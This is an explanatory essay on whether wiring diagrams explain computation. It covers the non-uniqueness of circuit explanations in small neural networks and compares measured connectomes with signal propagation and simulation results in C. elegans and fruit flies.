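Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual standards lead to a single explanation, a question known as identifiability. They chose networks small enough for a computer to check every possibility. The main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it computes XOR, meaning that its output is on when exactly one input is on.

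Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. One is "at least one input is on, but not both". Another is "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". Explaining the network requires identifying which combination it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly after everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, requiring each interpretation to match the neurons' activity on every input. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

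A made-up network with two hidden neurons shows how this can happen. Let the inputs *x* and *y* be 0 or 1, let the neurons be *p* = *x* + *y* and *q* = max(0, 2*x* + 2*y* − 1), and let the output be 3*p* − 2*q*. When both inputs are 0, *p*, *q* and the output are all 0. When exactly one input is 1, all three are 1. When both inputs are 1, *p* is 2, *q* is 3 and the output is 0, so the network computes XOR. Two readings of the neurons fit these values perfectly. In the first, *p* means "at least one input is 1" (true when *p* is 1 or 2) and *q* means "both inputs are 1" (true when *q* is 3). In the second, *p* means "both inputs are 1" (true when *p* is 2) and *q* means "at least one input is 1" (true when *q* is 1 or 3).

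An experiment can test the two readings. When one input is on, *p* and *q* are both 1. The experiment then sets *p* to 0, its value when neither input is on. On the first reading, this changes "at least one is on" from yes to no, so the output should switch off. On the second, *p* meant "both are on", which was already no, so the output should stay on. The output becomes −2, which is off, so the second reading fails the test.

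Méloux and colleagues used this kind of experiment in their other approach. They started with a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons whose activity could stand in for its steps when values were swapped between inputs. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, but both passed, with a total of 159 ways to match their steps to neurons. Causal tests therefore reduced the number of explanations but did not always leave just one.

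The problem was worse in bigger networks. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one explanation under the second approach, and none did under the first. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

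These results may not extend to other networks, because XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives an explanation few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. The circuit test is also lenient, because it shows what part of a network could do by itself, and the intact network may not rely on that part. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation would have to account for the whole network or justify leaving parts out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because size did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They agree that large language models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

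They also question whether having several explanations is a problem. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but predict the same results, so they don't have to choose between them. Something similar may be true of networks. If two explanations predict the same output for every input and after every possible intervention, an investigator with complete access can't tell which is right and can only choose the more useful one. If they differ anywhere, complete access lets the investigator run the deciding experiment, as Stander and colleagues did by replacing the activation function. It also lets other people repeat the work on the same network, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did with the published Clock. But somebody still has to think of the rival explanation and of the experiment that would separate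 the two, because a complete record of a machine's activity doesn't supply either, as Jonas and Kording's study of a chip showed.

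## Stimulating a mapped nervous system: the worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Biologists don't know these neurons as well as engineers know the transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip, but they can test directly whether the map predicts where signals go. They activate one neuron, watch the others and compare the result with the map.

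Many people hailed the 1986 map as a blueprint for how signals flow through the worm's brain (The Transmitter, *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*). The map had a large gap in the ventral cord, a bundle of nerve fibres along the belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, earlier attempts to fill the gap assumed without good reason that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the rest. Anatomists have since mapped more worms, including both sexes. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) used newer maps to sort the network into ten groups that roughly match kinds of behaviour, but he describes the functions of many neurons as still unknown.

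Researchers long struggled to identify individual neurons in whole-brain recordings. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini solved this with a strain of worm whose neurons glow in different colours. The team compared recordings with the connectome and found no correlation between how strongly two neurons connect and how similar their activity is. Another group replicated the result a year later. But these studies covered only neurons that happened to be active, and two neurons can be active together because a third one drives both.

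### Activating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, avoided this problem by causing the activity themselves. They bred worms in which every neuron made two proteins. One activates the neuron under purple light, and the other glows more brightly as calcium rises inside the neuron, which happens when the neuron is active. The worms also had Yemini's colour labels.

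Each worm lay awake but immobilised under a microscope that scanned its head twice a second. Every 30 seconds a computer picked a neuron, mostly at random, and aimed a laser at it for half a second, in a spot the size of one cell. This produced about as much activity as an odour does. A session lasted up to 40 minutes, enough for 80 stimulations. Randi and colleagues combined data from 113 worms to cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs among the 188 neurons in the head.

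To decide which neurons had responded, they compared the recordings with others made without stimulation. They called a pair "functionally connected" if the second neuron's response differed reliably from this baseline, with a threshold that should let in about 5 per cent false alarms. Of all the pairs, 1,310, or 6 per cent, passed. They used a separate test to find pairs in which the second neuron reliably failed to respond, and called these "functionally non-connected". Many pairs passed neither test, so the true number of connections is probably higher.

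Some results matched what the anatomy suggests. For example, stimulating the neuron AVE on the right side of the head activated the neuron AVA on the same side. AVE has many synapses onto AVA, and both are involved in backward movement.

The method has several weaknesses. Calcium changes more slowly than voltage, so the recordings blur the order of fast events. Inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active, so the finding that 11 per cent of functional connections are inhibitory is probably an underestimate. The added genes also reduced the worms' crawling speed to about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Because the laser activated one neuron at a time, the experiment could not reveal responses that need two neurons to be active at once.

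The atlas also averages over worms and trials, but responses to the same stimulation varied in size, timing and sometimes even sign. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial, so an average over trials can miss changes that matter for its behaviour. An average is enough to test whether signals usually follow the wiring, but it may not describe any particular worm.

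### How well the wiring predicted the responses

Neurons with a direct connection were the most likely to respond to each other, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route between neurons grew longer. On average, the shortest route between two functionally connected neurons had 2.1 steps. But Randi and colleagues classified "a large fraction" of the directly wired pairs as functionally non-connected. This may be partly because they counted a pair as wired if any one of their four worm maps showed even a single contact between the two neurons, and some of those contacts may not exist in most worms.

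Stimulating one neuron can affect another through many routes, but the number of synapses between the two describes only the direct route. Randi and colleagues built a connectome-constrained model that includes every route. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and its sign from the genes active in the two cells. For the other parameters, they used values common in worm modelling. Then they stimulated the simulated neurons one by one.

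Pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to have larger responses in the worms. Over all pairs, however, the agreement was poor. Randi and colleagues measured it with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time. The formula is

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared differences from the average)

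Suppose two pairs have responses of 1 and 3, and a model predicts 1 and 0. The squared errors are 0 and 9. Guessing the average of 2 for both pairs would give squared errors of 1 and 1, so *R*² is 1 − 9/2 = −3.5. The worm model's *R*² was also below zero, partly because it made similar mistakes on pairs that had a large response even though the wiring seemed to allow almost none.

The assumed strengths and signs could have caused the mismatch, so Randi and colleagues next chose the values that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections to the map. The agreement improved but remained poor.

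### Signals that bypass the synapses

Another possible reason for the mismatch is that some signals don't use synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, and monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, into the fluid between cells. These molecules drift and affect any neuron with a matching receptor, whether or not it touches the sender. Randi and colleagues wanted to know whether they also carry fast signals between neurons, in addition to slowly modulating circuits.

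Neurons store neuropeptides in small packets called dense-core vesicles, and need a protein called UNC-31 to release them. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms without this protein. Many functional connections remained, as expected if they depend on synapses, but a smaller proportion of neuron pairs had them than in ordinary worms. The mutants' responses also matched the wiring better, though still not well.

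The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has only a few, weak outgoing synapses but makes several neuropeptides. When Randi and colleagues stimulated it in ordinary worms, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the model predicted no response. All three have receptors for RID's peptides, and in the mutants their responses shrank or vanished.

A search of the whole atlas found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in ordinary worms and functionally non-connected in mutants. Classifying a pair as non-connected requires positive evidence that a neuron did not respond, so the smaller number of mutants is unlikely to explain these cases. Most of the pairs have a matching peptide and receptor, and their signals were about as fast as those of other pairs. These pairs make up only 4 per cent of the 1,310 functional connections, but the search would miss any pair that communicates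 through both synapses and peptides.

Biologists can map this "wireless" signalling by finding out which neurons make each chemical and which have a receptor for it. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues did this for the monoamines and some of the neuropeptides in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2016). They found that the monoamine network is star-shaped, with a few hubs that broadcast to many other neurons. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues published a much fuller map of the peptide signalling in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023). The Transmitter reports that a neuron has, on average, more peptide connections than synaptic ones. One of the map's main hubs is a neuron type called AVD, which also appeared often among the 53 pairs.

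Such a map shows which neurons could communicate, and this depends on how far a peptide can travel. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* (2025) compares maps of three related worms under different assumptions about this distance. The strictest assumption allows signals only between fibres in the same bundle, while a looser one allows them anywhere within the same region of the body (head, middle or tail). The peptides and receptors of particular neurons differ considerably between the species, but the overall network is dense in all three.

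It is unclear how much of this applies to larger animals. Mammals have neuropeptides too, including in the cortex, but Randi and colleagues note that diffusion may work especially well in an animal as small as a worm.

### Predicting activity without stimulation

Randi and colleagues also tested whether their atlas could predict the brain's activity when nobody stimulates it. For each functional connection, they had calculated a kernel, a curve that describes how the second neuron responds over time to activity in the first. If the kernel is 0, 0.5 and 0.25 at three successive moments, a pulse of size 1 in the first neuron produces 0, 0.5 and 0.25 in the second. If an identical pulse follows one moment later, the two responses add up to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25.

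With these kernels they simulated the network and calculated which neurons' activity should rise and fall together. They compared the predictions with recordings from worms that lacked the light-activated protein. Synapse counts alone predicted the correlations poorly. The connectome-constrained model did better, and the kernels did best, especially when the simulation started from a particular set of six neurons. The comparison somewhat favored the kernels, because they were derived from recordings of calcium activity, the same kind of data being predicted, while the connectome-constrained model depended on assumed values.

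### Comparing the two networks

Even if individual connections don't match, the connectome and the atlas might have a similar overall organisation. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues tested this in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024, published in *PRX Life* in 2025). They treated both as networks of the same neurons and used a statistical method to sort the neurons of each network into modules according to their patterns of connection.

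The modules in the two networks overlapped slightly more than they would by chance. The only clear match was the pharynx, the muscular tube the worm feeds with. Its neurons form a nearly separate nervous system, and they had their own module in both networks, but signals were less confined to the pharynx than expected from the wiring. The other signalling modules still made some biological sense, since most contained an unusually large share of sensory neurons, motor neurons or the interneurons that connect them.

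Dvali and colleagues also could not detect an overall flow of signals in the atlas from sensory neurons to interneurons to motor neurons. Synapses run mainly in that direction, and people usually expect signals to do the same.

The anatomical and signalling networks each have a "rich club", a group of highly connected neurons that also connect densely to one another. The signalling club has 16 members with at least 25 connections each. Only two of them, the left and right AVE neurons, also belong to the anatomical club. Across all the neurons, the correlation between a neuron's number of anatomical connections and its number of signalling connections was only 0.22.

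Dvali and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many synapses may have little effect, or a neuron with many targets may affect each only weakly. Neuropeptides add connections that the anatomical map lacks. Dvali also told The Transmitter that some connections might be active only in certain situations or internal states.

Part of the difference would exist even if every signal travelled through the wiring, because the atlas counts responses that arrive by indirect routes. In a chain where neuron 1 excites 2, 2 excites 3 and 3 excites 4, the first three neurons each have one outgoing synapse, but stimulating neuron 1 activates three others, while stimulating neuron 3 activates only one. Neuron 1 is therefore the hub of the signalling network, which counting outgoing synapses would not reveal. The mismatch in hubs is good evidence against judging a neuron's influence by counting its synapses,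 but weaker evidence that signals travel outside the wiring.

Uneven sampling may also have affected the list of hubs. Randi's team had observed some neurons more often than others, and a neuron's number of observations correlated with its number of signalling connections at 0.71. Dvali and colleagues found that the hubs had more connections than uneven sampling would explain. They treated every connection as either present or absent, so a comparison that included connection strengths might find more similarity.

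### Fitting the wiring to the signals

The strongest reply to the 2023 results came from the same laboratory. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a 2024 preprint by Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, fitted a new model to part of the stimulation data. The model computes each neuron's activity at the next moment as a weighted sum of other neurons' current activity, plus any stimulation and random noise. A weight can differ from zero only if the connectome has a synapse between the two neurons.

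A simple model of this kind can still account for responses between neurons that aren't directly connected. Suppose neuron 1 connects to neuron 2 with a weight of 0.5, and neuron 2 connects to neuron 3 with a weight of 0.4. If the experimenter sets neuron 1's activity to 1, neuron 2 reaches 0.5 one step later, and neuron 3 reaches 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 a step after that.

Creamer and colleagues tested the model on worms they had not used for fitting. Its predictions matched the measured responses 92 per cent as well as responses from one group of worms matched those from another. For example, if the two groups' responses had a correlation of 0.5, the model's predictions would have a correlation of 0.46 with the measured responses. This score allows for variation between worms, which no model of the average worm could predict. The earlier comparison had measured the model against perfect agreement,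 which is one reason its result looked worse, although noise alone would not push *R*² below zero.

The most important test compared the model with versions that had the same number of connections but a shuffled connectome. The shuffled versions did much worse, so the actual wiring carries information about where signals go. The model could also predict the activity of some neurons from that of the others, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory suggests it should.

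Adding connections that are not in the connectome did not improve the predictions. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". That is hard to reconcile with the responses to RID, unless the fitted model represents peptide signals as synaptic ones. This may be possible because indirect routes connect RID to the three types of neuron that responded. Those routes depend on single contacts found in only one of four mapped worms, but a fitting procedure that included them could make them strong. Testing the model against mutant worms would reveal this error, because the mutants lose the response but keep the synapses. Creamer said that wireless signalling could be very important for individual connections, and that differences between worms might hide some of it.

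The wiring alone still did not predict the responses, because the model needed the stimulation data to set its weights. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, also said that the source of the causality is hidden inside the model. He suggested testing the model on a part of the nervous system that people already understand fairly well, such as the sensory pathways.

*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small read-out that turned their activity into answers to benchmark tasks. Randomised networks of the same size often did better than the real ones, though the results depended heavily on the settings and on how anatomists had measured the connections. This doesn't contradict Creamer's result, because a network can help predict the worm's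 own signals without being well suited to tasks chosen by engineers.

### Simulating the worm

Modellers have also combined the wiring with other data to reproduce the worm's behaviour. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) describes a simulation of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling, with input from more than a hundred others. The modellers took the connections from the connectome and the properties of the cells from recordings of living worms. The simulated neurons switch between activity for forward and backward crawling at seemingly random moments, much as the real ones do. The published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, includes a small signal propagation map, which the modellers made by stimulating the simulated neurons one at a time, as Randi's team had done in the animal.

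*Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) describes modWorm, a larger simulation that includes the worm's body. The simulation links the wiring of the whole nervous system outside the pharynx to muscles, posture and the worm's sense of its own position. When the modellers applied simple stimuli, the simulated worm produced recognisable patterns of movement. They also removed neurons from the model and compared its reactions to touch with earlier ablation experiments on living worms. But they adjusted the connection strengths to fit only some behaviours, and they warn that the model may reproduce others inaccurately.

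Realistic movement is weak evidence that such a simulation works like the animal. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a worm's connectome to a simulated fly. The worm's neurons received sensory signals from the fly's body, and an artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, so their wiring could not have evolved to control them. The trained network made up for the use of the wrong animal's connectome, so it could also make up for errors in a model that uses the right one.

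## Simulations built from measured wiring: fly and mouse

The fruit fly has more than five hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but physiologists have spent decades recording from its cell types one at a time. Modellers can therefore build a simulation from the fly's wiring and check it against recordings they did not use to build it.

### The fly's connectomes

In 2024 a large consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The map left out the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, so nobody could use it to follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. A male connectome with both the brain and the nerve cord appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, it has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. The team cut the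 nervous system into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year. Male and female brains share about 95 per cent of their cells, and the rest may account for behaviours such as courtship and egg laying.

Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes a companion study that traced taste receptors on the legs, wings and mouthparts to circuits for walking and swallowing. Inês de Haan Vicente, who worked on it, calls the resulting diagram a "hypothesis-generation tool", since experimenters can use it to choose which neurons to manipulate first. Seung (2024) had already used wiring to generate hypotheses in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*. He predicted from connections in the fly's visual system that six cell types respond to the local orientation of a stimulus and belong to a circuit for seeing shapes. He left these predictions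 for experimenters to test, which is riskier than explaining responses that physiologists already know.

### Motion detection

The fly's optic lobe, which processes signals from the eye, repeats its wiring much more exactly than the cortex does. Each of the eye's 700 to 900 facets has its own column of neurons, and many cell types occur exactly once per column. If repeated wiring reveals a simple algorithm in any part of a brain, it should do so in the optic lobe.

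Biologists had a candidate algorithm long before they had the wiring. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt worked out a motion detector from the way beetles turned when patterns moved around them. The detector compares the light at two neighbouring points, *A* and *B*. It multiplies the earlier signal from each point by the current signal from the other, and subtracts one product from the other:

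output(*t*) = *A*(*t* − 1) × *B*(*t*) − *B*(*t* − 1) × *A*(*t*)

Suppose a bright spot passes *A* at time 0 and *B* at time 1. The output at time 1 is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. If the spot moves the other way, the output is 0 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so the sign gives the direction. The formula also predicts an illusion called reverse-phi. If the spot is bright (+1) at *A* but dark (−1) when it reaches *B*, the output is −1, as if it had moved backwards, and flies respond as if it had.

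Physiologists later found that two families of cells, T4 and T5, are the first in the fly's visual pathway to prefer one direction of motion. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each family has four subtypes, one for each main direction.

Lappalainen and colleagues asked how much of this they could predict from the wiring and the task. Their model, called flyvis, combines several partial reconstructions of the optic lobe into one local circuit of 64 cell types and repeats that circuit across 721 columns. This produces 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Written out, the voltage *V* of neuron *i* follows

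*τ*ᵢ d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = −*V*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + (sum over all inputs *j* of *s*ᵢⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ × max(0, *V*ⱼ)) + light

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses, taken from the connectome. The time constant *τ*, the resting level *b* and the strength *s* of a single synapse are unknown, except for the sign of *s*, which comes from data on the cells' neurotransmitters and receptors. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all neurons of one type share the same *τ* and *b*, and that all connections from one type to another share the same *s*. So ten synapses from one type to another are twice as strong as five, but five synapses between a different pair of types may be stronger than either.

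This leaves only 734 unknown numbers: 65 time constants, 65 resting levels and 604 synapse strengths. One cell type counts twice because it has two compartments. Without the connectome there would have been well over a million unknowns. The number is this small because the modellers assumed that the columns' contents repeat too, as in the chip whose cells all hold the same table.

To find the 734 numbers, they trained the network to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction in which each part of an image moves, in scenes from the animated film *Sintel*. A small artificial network converted the simulated neurons' activity into this estimate. Because this second network received the activity from only one moment at a time, it could not detect motion itself, so the simulated fly neurons had to. The training used no recordings from flies.

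Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such models, which ended up with different parameters, and compared the predictions of the ten that did best at the task with the results of 26 earlier studies. Physiologists know whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also predicted that T4 cells prefer moving bright edges, that T5 cells prefer moving dark edges, and that the cells that provide their input have no preferred direction.

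A cell can only prefer a direction if it receives lopsided input from several columns. Nineteen cell types do, but the models predicted a preference in only 12 of them, so they did not simply pick out every type with suitable inputs. Some of the 12, such as TmY3, are not part of the known pathway and could form a second one.

When the modellers kept the full connectome but chose the unknown numbers at random, the network still predicted well which cells prefer light or dark, but it predicted direction preferences poorly. Predictions were also poor when they trained the network on the task using only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring. To predict the motion detectors, they needed both the detailed wiring and the knowledge that the circuit detects motion, which belongs to Marr's top level and did not come from the connectome.

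### A spiking model of the whole brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the female fly brain without training the model. They set nearly all the electrical properties to values from earlier work, and the only free parameter is the effect of a single synapse. Each neuron's voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and each incoming spike raises or lowers it in proportion to the number of synapses between the two neurons. Whether a spike raises or lowers the voltage depends on the chemical the sending neuron releases, which is predicted by software. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets. If each synapse added 0.25 millivolts and the threshold were 7 millivolts above rest, a neuron would need 28 excitatory synapses active at once to fire.

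When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. In the simulation, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated several of the motor neurons that control this movement, including MN9, which lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons on one side activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which is consistent with how real flies curve the proboscis towards food. After Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations.

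Shiu and colleagues then tested the model's predictions in living flies, using light to activate 106 cell types in the feeding region one at a time and watching for movement. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 it predicted would do nothing, four also lifted it. They put the accuracy above 90 per cent, but a model that always predicted no movement would have been right for 92 of the 106 types. A more informative result is that the simulation identified 10 of the 14 types that do cause movement, without any fitting to the individual cell types.

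Two of the model's errors may reflect features of the fly brain that it leaves out. Phantom neurons make real flies extend the proboscis but did nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a cell type called Scapula, which inhibits another, Roundup, which drives the motor neurons. In a living fly, Phantom may work by suppressing Scapula, which frees Roundup to act. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Scapula has no activity for Phantom to suppress. Another cell type, Usnea, matters a great deal in real flies but not in the simulation. When Shiu and colleagues disabled an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent, so Usnea probably relies on the kind of wireless signal that Randi's team found in the worm.

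Feeding is a favourable case for the model because the behaviour starts at identified sensory cells, ends at identified motor neurons and may not need much ongoing activity. The model can predict which cells take part in such a reflex, but it doesn't include learning, so it can't show how experience changes the response. Shiu and colleagues also don't expect it to predict exact firing rates.

### The head-direction ring

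The fly's compass is the strongest case so far of an algorithm that can be inferred from wiring. Anatomists can infer the computation itself, whereas the layout of the cerebellum allowed them to infer a way of learning.

A walking fly keeps track of which way it is facing, even in the dark. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain. At any moment, one part of the ring was active. This bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, and it persisted when the lights were off. Theorists had proposed circuits of this kind, called ring attractors, in the 1990s to explain how rats know their heading.

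The connectome contains the parts the theory requires. About 50 neurons called EPG cells carry the bump, with each position on the ring standing for one heading. Loops of excitation sustain the bump, and inhibitory cells called Δ7 suppress the opposite side of the ring so that a second bump can't form. Two sets of PEN cells, one on each side of the brain, receive the bump and send it back to the ring shifted by a step, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other.

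To see how these connections add up turns, suppose the activity is 1, 2 and 1 at places 2, 3 and 4 on the ring, and zero elsewhere. One set of PEN cells returns a copy moved up by one place, and the other returns a copy moved down by one. If the fly isn't turning, both copies return at half strength. Adding them to the original gives 0.5, 2, 3, 2 and 0.5 at places 1 to 5, which is still centred on place 3. If a turn raises the first copy to 0.75 and lowers the second to 0.25, the total is 0.25, 1.5, 3, 2.5 and 0.75, and the centre moves to 3.25. The excitation and inhibition then restore the bump's shape, and the next step moves it again. In this way, the circuit adds up turning speed over time to give the fly's heading.

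In an unreviewed preprint, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) positioned the EPG cells using only which PEN cells they connect with, and they formed a ring. Inhibition through Δ7 cells, which Liu had not used to position them, was strongest between cells on opposite sides of the ring.

Liu then simulated 155 neurons of the compass with 400 combinations of six unmeasured properties, such as the strength of excitation and the time constants. The measured wiring held a bump in 42 per cent of these combinations. Shuffling the connections between EPG and PEN cells reduced this to 10 per cent, shuffling the outputs of the Δ7 cells reduced it to 5 per cent, and rewiring the whole circuit reduced it to zero. About half of the partly shuffled circuits that still tracked turns moved the bump the wrong way. When the measured wiring tracked turns, it moved the bump in the direction the anatomy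 implies in 86 per cent of cases.

Several things make this circuit interpretable. Heading is a single quantity that returns to its starting value after a full turn, and the circuit is also arranged as a ring. Each kind of connection has one function: sustaining the bump of activity, suppressing competing activity or moving the bump. This layout develops in every fly, while the associations each fly has to learn between headings and landmarks are mainly in the connections from visual neurons to the ring. Researchers also had the theory and the recordings before they had the complete wiring, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has yet used a connectome in this way to discover an algorithm that wasn't already suspected.

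Even the compass's behavior cannot be deduced exactly from its wiring. Liu's simulations lost the bump in more than half of the combinations tested, and whether they did depended largely on the balance between excitation and inhibition. Liu cites a preprint by Yad and Nabila in which a compass with shuffled wiring could hold a heading, though not on a ring, after training adjusted each neuron separately. Yad and Nabila also found that two reconstructions of the compass circuit can differ about as much as two individual flies do.

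### Fair comparisons with shuffled wiring

The test in which Shiu's team shuffled the connection strengths is a null-wiring comparison. If the measured network does a job and a shuffled version doesn't, modellers usually conclude that the wiring matters for the job. Liu's main argument is that the result can depend on how they choose the properties that a connectome leaves open, and the preprint compares three ways of choosing them:

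- Adjust the unmeasured properties until the real wiring works, then give the shuffled network the same values. Liu describes this as current practice.
- Adjust them separately for each network and compare the best results.
- Do the same, but allow only values that agree with independent measurements from flies.

Suppose the real wiring scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on three possible settings, A, B and C, and the shuffled wiring scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. Under the first protocol, the modeller chooses A, where the real wiring works, and finds an advantage of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Under the second, each network gets its best setting, and the advantage is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If measurements rule out A, the third protocol compares 0.6 with 0.8, and the real wiring scores 0.2 lower.

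Liu's model of the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells predict reward or punishment, gave a very similar result. Each smell activates a small fraction of about 5,000 Kenyon cells, which connect to 96 output neurons. Dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells, much as the climbing fibre's signal does in the cerebellum. The model learned 60 smells in sequence, and Liu measured how many it still classified correctly at the end. Liu built the null networks by exchanging Kenyon cells' outputs across the three subtypes of these cells. The real wiring's accuracy was about nine percentage points higher than the null networks' under each of the first two protocols, and about nine points lower under the third.

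The outcome depended on one unmeasured quantity, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. This subtype makes up 917 of the 5,177 Kenyon cells, or 18 per cent, but physiologists report that it is the most excitable, so its share of the active cells should be higher. In the model, the real wiring did better when the share was lower than 18 per cent. It learned adequately in only 26 of the 105 settings where the share was higher. Anyone who adjusted the model until it learned would therefore mostly select settings that do not match the fly.

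Recent imaging puts the α′β′ share of active cells far higher, at about 44 per cent. A typical smell activates about 30 per cent of the α′β′ cells, 10 per cent of the 1,771 αβ cells and 7 per cent of the 2,489 γ cells, or about 275, 177 and 174 cells. When Liu ran the model with shares around 44 per cent, the real wiring learned adequately in one of 120 settings and finished near chance, while the two kinds of shuffled network learned in about 30 per cent of settings. Flies do learn smells, so the model must be missing something, or its task must differ from what the imaging measured.

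Other conclusions held under every protocol Liu could test. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning by 0.22 to 0.40 under all three. The compass kept its advantage under the first two; the third was available only for the mushroom body. The wiring that carries smell signals to the Kenyon cells made no clear difference in 99 per cent of settings, which fits earlier evidence that these connections are largely random.

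Liu also measured the bias directly by labeling one shuffled network "real" and comparing it with others from the same family. Under the first protocol, the labeled network had an advantage on average in all six families of shuffles. For one shuffle of the compass, the bias was 0.18, compared with a reported advantage of 0.42 for the measured wiring.

These results need some caution. Liu found the mushroom-body reversal by exploring the data, then wrote down four predictions and tested them on new simulations. All four held, but the new simulations included only 11 settings in the relevant range where the real wiring learned. The argument about protocols doesn't depend on this circuit, though, and the toy example is enough to show that the first protocol can mislead.

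A null network also has to preserve the relevant properties of the real one. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, another unreviewed preprint, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) attached a model of the fly's eye to the whole-brain connectome and trained it to judge images. Training could weaken a connection or change its sign, but could not make it stronger than its synapse count. Before any training, the network distinguished blue circles from yellow ones with 92 per cent accuracy. After training, it could also identify which of two colours had more dots. Its accuracy was 64 per cent when one colour had one and a half times as many dots as the other, and 85 per cent when it had five times as many.

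The measured wiring did slightly better than two kinds of shuffled network in which connections kept their original lengths, but worse than networks with randomly chosen targets. At telling circles from stars, the random networks scored 70 per cent and the measured wiring 64 per cent. Random targets are further away, so those networks need much more wiring. The preprint's abstract concludes that the fly's network is better for the same amount of wiring, but one of the preprint's controls contradicts this. Correig-Fraga and colleagues deleted connections from a random network until its total length equalled the fly's, and it still beat the fly's wiring. The fly's wiring did better only against networks that also matched how that length is divided between short and long connections. Signals had only three steps to travel from the eye to the cells that gave the answer, which probably favoured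 networks with long connections.

### Fifty solutions with the same wiring

Liu's most striking test reflected the position of every connection within flyvis's column grid, which in effect turned the network upside down. With suitable parameters and a reversed read-out, the reflected network can do almost as well as the original. But with the parameters that training had found for the real wiring, it did worse than a network whose connections had been spatially scrambled, in all 50 models. Another 20,000 training steps narrowed the gap, but the reflected network still ranked below the scrambled one. A modeller who didn't know about the symmetry would have concluded that the upside-down wiring was poor.

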